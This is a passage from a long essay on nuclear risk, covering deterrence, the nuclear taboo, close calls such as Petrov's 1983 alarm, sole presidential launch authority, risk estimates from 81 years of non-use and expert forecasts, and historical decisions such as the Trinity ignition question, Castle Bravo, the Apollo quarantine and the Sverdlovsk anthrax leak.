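(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 > 0,

which requires p to be below about 1 per cent. A leader who calculates in this way would hold back even if he thought retaliation unlikely.

Nuclear-armed states have behaved much as deterrence theory predicts. They have seldom fought each other directly, and when they have, as China and the Soviet Union did in 1969, they kept the fighting small. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.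 Their restraint is in one sense a success for deterrence, but the episode is also a warning, because the fear of nuclear war did not prevent the attack.

Deterrence also depends on what leaders know. Matt Korda, a SIPRI researcher, warns that leaders of increasingly authoritarian states may not receive accurate data in a nuclear crisis. A ruler whose officials fear him could misjudge whether an attack is coming, much as Mao misjudged the harvest.

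Fear of retaliation cannot explain every case of non-use. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, although neither opponent had any. Each superpower had to consider how the other might respond, but the risk was much smaller than in a direct war between them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, apparently without much fear of a nuclear reply.

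### The nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders held back from using nuclear weapons because they had come to see them as unacceptable, even where they would bring a military advantage. She traced this slow change through the records of American decisions from 1945 to the Gulf War of 1991. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wanted to break down what he considered a false distinction between nuclear and other weapons, and in 1955 President Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets as one would use a bullet. But in 1972, when Richard Nixon suggested using a nuclear bomb in Vietnam, Henry Kissinger answered that this would be too much.

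The records also contain practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons. In 1966 a group of American scientists that included Freeman Dyson studied the use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They found few good targets and warned that American bases would make easier targets if the enemy ever obtained such weapons. Colin Powell, the top American general in 1991, ordered a similar study for the war against Iraq and concluded that nuclear weapons were impractical on the battlefield. Historians cannot easily tell whether practical reasons mattered more than revulsion, because officials who felt revulsion may still have made practical arguments to persuade colleagues.

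Experiments can separate aversion to nuclear weapons from judgements about their military usefulness. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) gave about 750 Americans a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. The president could destroy the laboratory with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success. When the conventional strike was equally likely to succeed, 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional strike's chance of success was 70 per cent, and to 51 per cent when it was 45 per cent. Many people evidently had some aversion to nuclear weapons but would set it aside for a military advantage.

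Sagan and Valentino (2017) then tested a case in which the moral objection to using a nuclear weapon was much stronger. Several hundred Americans read about a war with Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. Fifty-six per cent preferred to drop the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent when it would kill 2 million. In the 2 million case, about 60 per cent said they would approve if the president chose to drop it.

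Later studies have mostly confirmed that the public is willing to support nuclear strikes, but they also show that this support can fall. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) found that large numbers of people in Britain, France and Israel also backed nuclear strikes that were expected to work better than conventional ones. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated the part of the Iran experiment that used conventional bombs, and support for the bombing fell when they first asked people to think about the laws of war. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that vivid information about what nuclear weapons do to people lowered support for using them.

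People answering a survey do not have to live with the decision. Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of Cold War games in which American officials and military officers acted out crises, and found that they were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The taboo may therefore be stronger among the people who make such decisions than among voters. This means voters are not a dependable check, and a president who felt no inhibition might find considerable public support for a nuclear strike.

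### Safeguards and false alarms

Fear and conscience do not prevent accidents. In January 1961, an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs, each over 250 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The breakup started the arming process. According to a later official report quoted by Rethink Priorities, "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" prevented a catastrophe.

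Governments have since made their weapons safer. From 1962 the Americans fitted coded locks to their nuclear weapons in Europe, so that soldiers or thieves could not use them without a code from higher command. They also required at least two people to be present whenever anyone handled a weapon, and designed newer bombs to survive fires and crashes without a nuclear explosion. Dozens of accidents have involved nuclear weapons, but none has caused a nuclear explosion. These measures prevent only unauthorised or accidental explosions, so a leader who believes a false warning can still order a launch.

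False warnings have been fairly common. In 1960 American computers reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty when the radar had detected the rising moon. In 1980 a fault produced warnings of an attack, and bomber crews prepared to take off. Rethink Priorities points to a list of 18 such close calls and notes that in many of them officers found no sign of an attack from any other system. The list can be read as evidence that the checks worked or that nuclear war nearly happened many times.

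The number of close calls alone does not show how likely each one was to lead to war. If each had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the probability of avoiding war in all 18 would be 0.9^18, or 15 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would be 83 per cent. The record therefore makes a very high risk per incident unlikely, but it is compatible with a risk higher than passengers would accept from an airline. Governments also keep recent incidents secret, so the list is probably incomplete.

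### B-59 and Stanislav Petrov

The B-59 incident, one of the best-known close calls, is less certain than popular accounts suggest. In the usual version, which Ord repeats, the submarine's captain and political officer were ready to fire and only Vasili Arkhipov refused. The main source is Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, whose account appeared in Russia about forty years later. Orlov wrote that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov did not describe a vote or a lone refusal. Other submariners questioned whether Savitsky gave the order at all.

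The historian Svetlana Savranskaya collected several of these recollections. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns nearby. He said a captain could easily have taken this for an attack. These accounts weaken the case that one man's veto saved the world, but the episode was still dangerous. The American sailors dropping warning charges did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, and the submarine captains apparently never received the message explaining the charges.

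Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later told journalists, including David Hoffman (*The Dead Hand*, 2009), that he had doubted anyone would start a war with five missiles and had not trusted the new system. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning.

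However, Petrov could not launch missiles himself. His job was to assess the warning and pass it on, and his superiors would have looked for confirmation from ground radar, which showed nothing. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders would not have launched on a satellite warning alone. If he is right, Petrov prevented a dangerous alert, but perhaps not a war. But nobody can be sure how Yuri Andropov, who was seriously ill and distrusted the Americans, would have reacted with only minutes to decide.

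### Luck

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas (2017) argues that scholars and officials are too ready to credit good management. He counts a case as luck when the outcome depended on something nobody controlled, or when controls failed but disaster did not follow. In October 1962, President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to invade Cuba. Neither he nor they knew that Soviet forces there already had about 100 battlefield nuclear warheads. Kennedy chose a blockade instead, and the crisis ended well.

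Luck and restraint can both be part of the explanation. Kennedy's caution and Petrov's judgement made it more likely that good luck would be enough. But luck gives the least reason for confidence about the future, and Pelopidas's evidence suggests that people in 1962 relied on it more than they realised.

### One person's order

In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. According to congressional researchers cited in IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*, military advisers may give an opinion, but the president does not need their approval, and no officer has a formal veto. A military aide follows the president with a briefcase of strike plans. The president chooses one and reads codes from a card to prove his identity, and the Pentagon's command centre then sends an encrypted order to the missile, submarine and bomber crews. *Trump Says He's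 the Most Powerful Man Ever*, a Common Dreams opinion article critical of the system, puts the time for a full launch at 5 to 15 minutes.

Almost none of the usual checks on a ruler can work in the minutes a US president may have to decide on a nuclear launch. Impeachment takes days at least. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can remove a president's powers immediately by telling Congress in writing that he is unfit, but they would have to agree within minutes. No rule requires the president to ask anyone whether a warning is genuine. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, but a single missile crew cannot stop a launch, because other crews can fire the same missiles. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training for missile crew duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the air force discharged him.

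James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in 1974, later said he had told commanders during Richard Nixon's last days in office to check any unusual order with him first. He had no clear legal right to give that instruction, and the story depends largely on his own word. In April 2026 a former CIA officer claimed that the top American general had blocked an attempt by President Trump to use the nuclear codes. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and the White House called it false.

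Sole authority began as a restraint, because Truman wanted to keep the bomb away from his generals. Its defenders now say that a president needs to act fast, because a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour. That is a reason to let one person order retaliation, but little reason to let one person start a nuclear war, since there would usually be time to consult others first.

A bill introduced repeatedly since 2017 makes this distinction. It would bar spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike, according to the text quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*. The ban would not apply once the defence secretary and the top general had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies. The latest version, from January 2025, had 33 co-sponsors across the two chambers but no hearings,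 according to Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*.

The American war with Iran in 2026 has made the possibility of nuclear use more immediate. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president's psychology raised the risk of nuclear use. Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* that by November more than 200 organisations had asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran. These warnings do not show that the president intended such an attack.

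### What 81 years without use can show

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened in the period they are studying. Laplace's rule of succession takes an event that has occurred s times in n trials and puts the chance of it occurring in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With 81 years since Nagasaki and no use in war, that is

(0 + 1)/(81 + 2) = 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent a year.

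The rule treats every possible rate as equally likely before the record is taken into account. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.6 per cent, so the estimate depends in good part on which assumption is used.

The record also puts a rough upper limit on the yearly risk of use. If that risk is p, the chance of 81 years without use is (1 − p)^81, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.6 per cent. The usual shortcut of dividing three by the number of years gives 3.7 per cent. A higher risk is hard to believe, but a very low one is consistent with the record.

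These calculations treat the risk as the same every year, although it was clearly higher during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. They also ignore changes in the number of nuclear states and in their leaders. Rethink Priorities counted the bombing of Japan as one use in 74 years, which gives a risk of about 1.4 per cent a year, but put little weight on the result because Japan could not retaliate.

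The absence of limited nuclear attacks since 1945 is real evidence, because if Truman had used a few bombs in Korea, historians would be writing about it today. Some people object that survivorship bias makes the record worthless as evidence, since nobody would be here to discuss it if things had gone worse. That objection would be decisive if every nuclear war killed everyone, but most would leave survivors.

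The risk of a very large war is harder to judge from the peaceful record, because such a war would leave fewer people to look back. Suppose the yearly risk had been 2 per cent, which gives a 19 per cent chance of 81 peaceful years, and that any war would have left only a third as many people alive. Out of 100 possible histories, 19 would be peaceful and 81 would contain a war, but those 81 would have only as many observers as 27 peaceful ones. About 19 in every 46 observers, or 41 per cent, would then see a peaceful record. Peace would still be evidence of a lower risk, but only about half as strong as if every history had the same number of observers. Philosophers disagree about whether to count observers in this way, but even if we should, the bias is large only for wars that kill most of humanity.

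### What experts expect

Forecasters can use information that a count of past events leaves out. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Spread evenly over 21 years, these come to about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year. The median answer among 401 members of the American public was 10 per cent.

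These figures are much lower than Laplace's 1.2 per cent, but they describe a different event. A single bomb dropped on a warship would end the 81-year record, while the forecasts count only catastrophes on the scale of 10 million deaths, far more than Hiroshima and Nagasaki caused together. The expert figure would be consistent with Laplace's if one nuclear attack in five led to such a catastrophe, and the superforecasters' figure if one in 25 did.

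| Source of the estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Any use in war | 1.2% |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler | War between the United States and Russia through a false alarm | 0.9% |
| Rethink Priorities | War between the United States and Russia for any reason | 0.38% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

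The second estimate, which Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published in 2013, is based on the frequency of past close calls, and its 90 per cent range is 0.02 to 7 per cent. The second and third estimates can't both be right, because the second gives war through a false alarm a higher probability than the third gives war for any reason.

The survey's figures are somewhat inconsistent. The median expert put the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack by 2030 at 1 per cent and the chance of one launched by mistake at 1.3 per cent, and thought the first would raise the risk of catastrophe to four times its original level and the second to three times. Multiplying the median forecast of 5 per cent by four and three gives 20 and 15 per cent, so the two routes together contribute about 0.4 per cent. But a steady risk of 0.24 per cent a year would come to more than 1 per cent by 2030.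 Perhaps the experts expect most of the danger later, or perhaps median answers from different people do not combine well.

Experts also disagree widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 18.5 per cent or more. There have been too few nuclear attacks to check who is right. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear attack on London in the following month, and that the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

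The yearly risk of some nuclear use is probably below 3 or 4 per cent, and the risk of a nuclear catastrophe is probably lower still. Even a yearly risk of 0.24 per cent adds up to about 21 per cent over a century.

### The arsenals in 2026

In January 2026 the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads, by SIPRI's estimate. Some 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Of the stockpiled warheads, 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year. China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal fastest, though it has far fewer than Russia or the United States.

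New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Experts cited in Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* said each side could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. Russia's foreign minister said soon after the expiry that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026).

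Kristensen and Korda write that AI already helps to run many nuclear command systems, though analysts assume that it mainly does support work such as maintenance and training. In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that Russia, China and the United States were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their arsenals. The same month, hackers sent false warnings of attack through public alert apps, according to The National's *Fake alerts warn of nuclear attack after Ukraine and Russian systems hacked* (2026). Those apps are separate from military early-warning systems.

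On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable and no plans for arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called the promise useful but "woefully insufficient", because their countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

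In a 2024 survey of experts by Williams and colleagues, summits between rivals did not change the median forecast of the risk of catastrophe. The median expert thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut that risk by a quarter, but gave governments a 15 per cent chance of building it.

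## Risks that governments took with dangerous technology

Most of the nuclear close calls began with a fault or a misread warning. In other cases, a few officials or scientists knew that their project might endanger people outside it, judged the danger small enough, and went ahead. Those people usually had no say and often did not know about the danger.

### Whether the Trinity test could ignite the air

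In the summer of 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer met with about eight colleagues in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made enough of them fuse, the energy might make nearby nuclei fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the world.

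Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's recollection that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, another member of the group, calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the journalist John Horgan, includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said he had been completely certain before the test.

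The fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from nuclear reactions than it loses, mainly as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared these two rates in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, when the United States had already exploded five atomic bombs. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the worst case. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but by a factor of just 1.6 at the worst temperature, which only far larger bombs could produce. They concluded that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started", as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They also asked for more work, because the argument was complex and they had few experiments to base it on.

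They were right about the physics. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way.

Many popular accounts say that the scientists put the odds of disaster at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, and its meaning is disputed. Horgan gives it as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of the popular figure. Nautilus describes three in a million as the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. The number is therefore poor evidence of what the physicists believed. It does show how much was at stake, because a three-in-a-million chance of killing 2.3 billion people amounts to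 about 6,900 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later.

Ord gives the physicists credit for checking at all, but points out that secrecy ruled out external review and that they had reason to hope for a reassuring answer, since they were building the bomb for their own country in wartime. He also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, was entitled to decide for everyone whether the checking had been thorough enough. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no sign that the physicists ever told the president about the risk. Hitler apparently did hear of a similar worry. Albert Speer, his armaments minister and not a very reliable witness, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted".

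Compton had weighed the risk against a Nazi victory. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, but the project continued. If the physicists had believed there was a small chance of igniting the air, they would by then have been accepting that risk for a much weaker reason. Time reported that Bethe assured a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but by then it was too late for the senators to influence the first test.

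### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Scientists at Los Alamos had predicted an explosion of about 5 megatons, roughly 350 times the size of the Hiroshima explosion. It was three times as large as they predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would stay inert.

Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, overnight weather briefings showed the wind turning towards inhabited atolls, but the American commanders decided to go ahead. The explosion was larger than expected. Fallout came down on Rongelap, more than 150 kilometres away, and the Americans took about two days to begin evacuating the islanders, many of whom had radiation sickness. It also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September.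 The boat was outside the danger zone that the United States had announced, but Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that it must have been inside.

The United States governed the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations, so the islanders lived under a democracy but had no vote in it. In April 1954 they petitioned the UN to stop the American nuclear tests there. The tests continued until 1958.

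Ord thinks Bravo should lower our confidence in the Trinity calculation. The same laboratory had spent longer on the Bravo prediction and knew more about fusion, yet it made a serious mistake. The comparison is limited because the ignition argument did not need an accurate prediction. It only had to show that losses exceeded gains, and the physicists had exaggerated the gains on purpose. Still, an unnoticed threefold underestimate of the gains would have wiped out the margin of 1.6 at the worst temperature.

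### Quarantine for the Apollo crews

The astronomer Carl Sagan warned in 1962 that astronauts might bring back organisms from the Moon that could destroy life on Earth. According to the National Archives' Prologue Magazine, most of his fellow scientists thought nothing could live there, but no politician would publicly accept even a remote risk. Congress paid for a laboratory in Houston where NASA would isolate the astronauts and the rocks they collected. NASA also had to agree on the procedures with public health, agriculture and wildlife officials, whereas no outsiders had a formal say before the Trinity nuclear test.

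The quarantine procedures failed anyway. Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck* that experts at a 1964 conference considered a quarantine necessary but expected it to fail. Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, went through the records and found many breaches. According to IFLScience's summary of his study, the Apollo 11 capsule vented air during its descent in July 1969, and the recovery team then opened it in the Pacific. Syfy reports that lunar material later reached 24 workers in the Houston laboratory. CTV News quotes Degroot as saying that, under officials' rough plans for a serious leak there, guards would seal the building at gunpoint and, as a last resort, bury it with everyone inside.

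NASA had considered leaving the crew in the capsule until a crane lifted it onto the ship, but that could have endangered the three men in a rough sea. NASA was also anxious to avoid delays because President Kennedy had promised a landing by the end of the decade. The decision to open the capsule was defensible for anyone who agreed that the Moon was almost certainly sterile, because the danger to the crew was much more likely than the danger to everyone else. Degroot concludes that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed". But NASA told politicians and the public that its safeguards were impermeable, so they never got to consider whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

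### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons four years earlier, but its leaders had secretly continued work on the weapons in this city of more than a million people. Residents did not know about the laboratory, so they could not object to it.

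Once people fell ill, secrecy did further harm. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, though they might have saved more lives if they had known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. American officials alleged an accident at a Soviet weapons plant, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on such weapons, found the Soviet account plausible for years. Soviet and then Russian officials kept denying the accident for about a decade, according to The Moscow Times.

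Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept tissue from the victims. They published their findings in 1993 with Russian and American colleagues, and Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, summarised the evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. By then he had led a team to the city to interview families and find out where each victim had been. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, had admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

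### What the four decisions had in common

The people who assessed the danger had a stake in the answer. Physicists building the bomb judged whether it was safe to test, Los Alamos predicted the size of its own explosion, and NASA designed a quarantine that could have delayed its Moon landing. This matters even if they were all honest, because someone who wants a project to go ahead may stop checking once the answer is reassuring but will usually recheck an alarming one.

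Most of the harm from a mistake would also have fallen on other people. Secrecy made this worse in three of the cases because those people could not hire their own experts or object in advance. But the Apollo quarantine was public and the deadline still took priority, so openness is not enough if nobody with an independent interest can delay the project.

Three of the four decisions were American, which counts against the view that elections prevent this kind of risk-taking. Inside a secret programme, a democracy can give a few people nearly as much freedom to act as a dictatorship can. The political system made more difference afterwards. The *Lucky Dragon* reached port two weeks after the Bravo test, and a Japanese newspaper published the crew's story within days. The people of Sverdlovsk waited thirteen years for an admission. This comparison gives some support to the claim about concentrated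 power, but American officials had not planned to publicise the injuries either. The news got out because the boat came from a country with its own free press.

### When the safety argument is wrong

When experts calculate that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, the figure is correct only if their argument is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to take this into account. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

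P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, which is the number experts normally report. P(X|not A) is the probability of disaster if the argument has a serious flaw, such as a wrong theory, a poor model or an arithmetic error.

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is almost all of the total risk and about a thousand times the claimed risk.

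A calculation that gave a much lower risk would hardly change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, put the chance that its Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole at less than 10^−40. If we replace one in a billion with that number in the formula and keep the other two the same, the answer is still one in a million.

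A second argument helps much more if it is independent of the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. The total risk in the example then falls to about two in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both contain the same mistake, the total is about one in ten million, some fifty times higher. Reviewers with the same training, data and employer are more likely to share a mistake, so adding more of them may achieve little. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project could have had a separate team analyse ignition from scratch and another make the strongest case against going ahead. Both would have been possible without breaking secrecy.

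Physicists also argue that the collider is safe because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years, and those bodies are still there. This argument needs some care too, because the products of a cosmic-ray collision usually fly off at great speed, while some of the collider's could stay behind.

The weak point of the formula is that somebody has to guess P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. A flawed proof may still have a true conclusion, and most errors in the Trinity calculation would not have meant that the bomb could ignite the air. If that risk is 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, allowing for mistakes makes no difference. Critics also worry that this reasoning would let anyone stop any project by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

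*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses that worry and proposes requiring less evidence to take a warning seriously when the possible harm is greater. One of its examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials challenged them, the company's managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. The engineers had relied on judgement and a few earlier flights, with no large trials to draw on. A warning from people who know the machine deserves more weight than a stranger's claim that the world will end, and taking it seriously may only require delaying the launch until the weather is warmer.

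### The unilateralist's curse

Bringing more people into a decision, which the argument so far has favoured, may increase the danger if each of them can act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take an action that is in fact harmful. Each judges the action honestly but imperfectly. The most optimistic of them takes it, and the others' doubts do not prevent this.

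If N people judge independently and each has a probability p of mistaking the harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the probability that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, even though nobody in the example is selfish or reckless.

Many landowners in Australia could have released wild rabbits, but it took only one for them to spread. In 1859, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two and released them because he thought a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

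Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for example by putting the matter to a vote. If the ten people in the example act only when at least six agree, the chance of a mistake falls from 40 per cent to less than one in 300,000, as long as their errors are unrelated. One person deciding alone has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake.

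In March 1939, Enrico Fermi, Edward Teller and Leo Szilard discussed whether to publish work showing that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish, but the other two did not, and he accepted the majority's decision. Ord uses this to show how the unilateralist's curse can be avoided. It also shows how hard that is, because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had not agreed to keep quiet and published within weeks.

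The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any of ten people can block a good proposal and each has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it, the chance that someone blocks it is again 40 per cent. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a broader objection, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People who acted against the majority have done a great deal of good. Abramova and Grinberg did so when they hid the tissue samples in Sverdlovsk, and a rule telling them to defer to their colleagues would have helped the cover-up.

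The curse is therefore a reason to let fewer people act alone, while the danger of a mistaken safety argument is a reason to let more people examine it. Both are possible if many people can see the evidence but several must agree before anyone acts. Secret programmes often do the reverse, since they keep the evidence from outsiders while each rival government can still act alone. But somebody would need enough power to stop the governments that disagreed in order to hold them all to a common decision.

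### Governments and scientists who held back

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. His defence secretary had asked for a review, and scientists outside the government, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, argued that the weapons added little to a country that already had nuclear ones and might one day help poorer enemies. Congress had also taken an interest after an army nerve gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. Nixon therefore gave up fairly little military advantage, and he acted after people outside his administration had begun to ask questions.

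It also made a treaty possible, but the treaty had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union secretly kept expanding its own programme for decades (Medical Xpress, 2016). Ken Alibek, who helped run it before he emigrated, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon.

Castle Bravo did much to bring about the test ban of 1963. After its fallout sickened the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, scientists and campaigners in many countries pressed for an end to testing, and researchers in the United States found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev another reason to agree. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They could detect violations from a distance, so they did not have to let inspectors in. The treaty still allowed underground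 tests, and the United States conducted more tests after it than before. The ban largely removed the harm to bystanders without much limiting the weapons. France and China did not sign, and China kept testing in the air until 1980.

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. The American government issued formal guidelines the following year. The field was small, most researchers depended on public grants, and few companies yet had money at stake. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Journalists attended, but the public otherwise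 had little part in the discussion. Soviet scientists also attended, and their government had already secretly begun to apply the new genetics to weapons.

In each of these cases, people held back when they gave up little by doing so and when someone outside the programme knew enough to complain. The test ban fits Haldane's hope that harm would teach people to build new checks well, since the harm was visible and most victims survived to describe it. Asilomar fits it less well, because the scientists acted before anyone was hurt.

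### How far famous cases mislead

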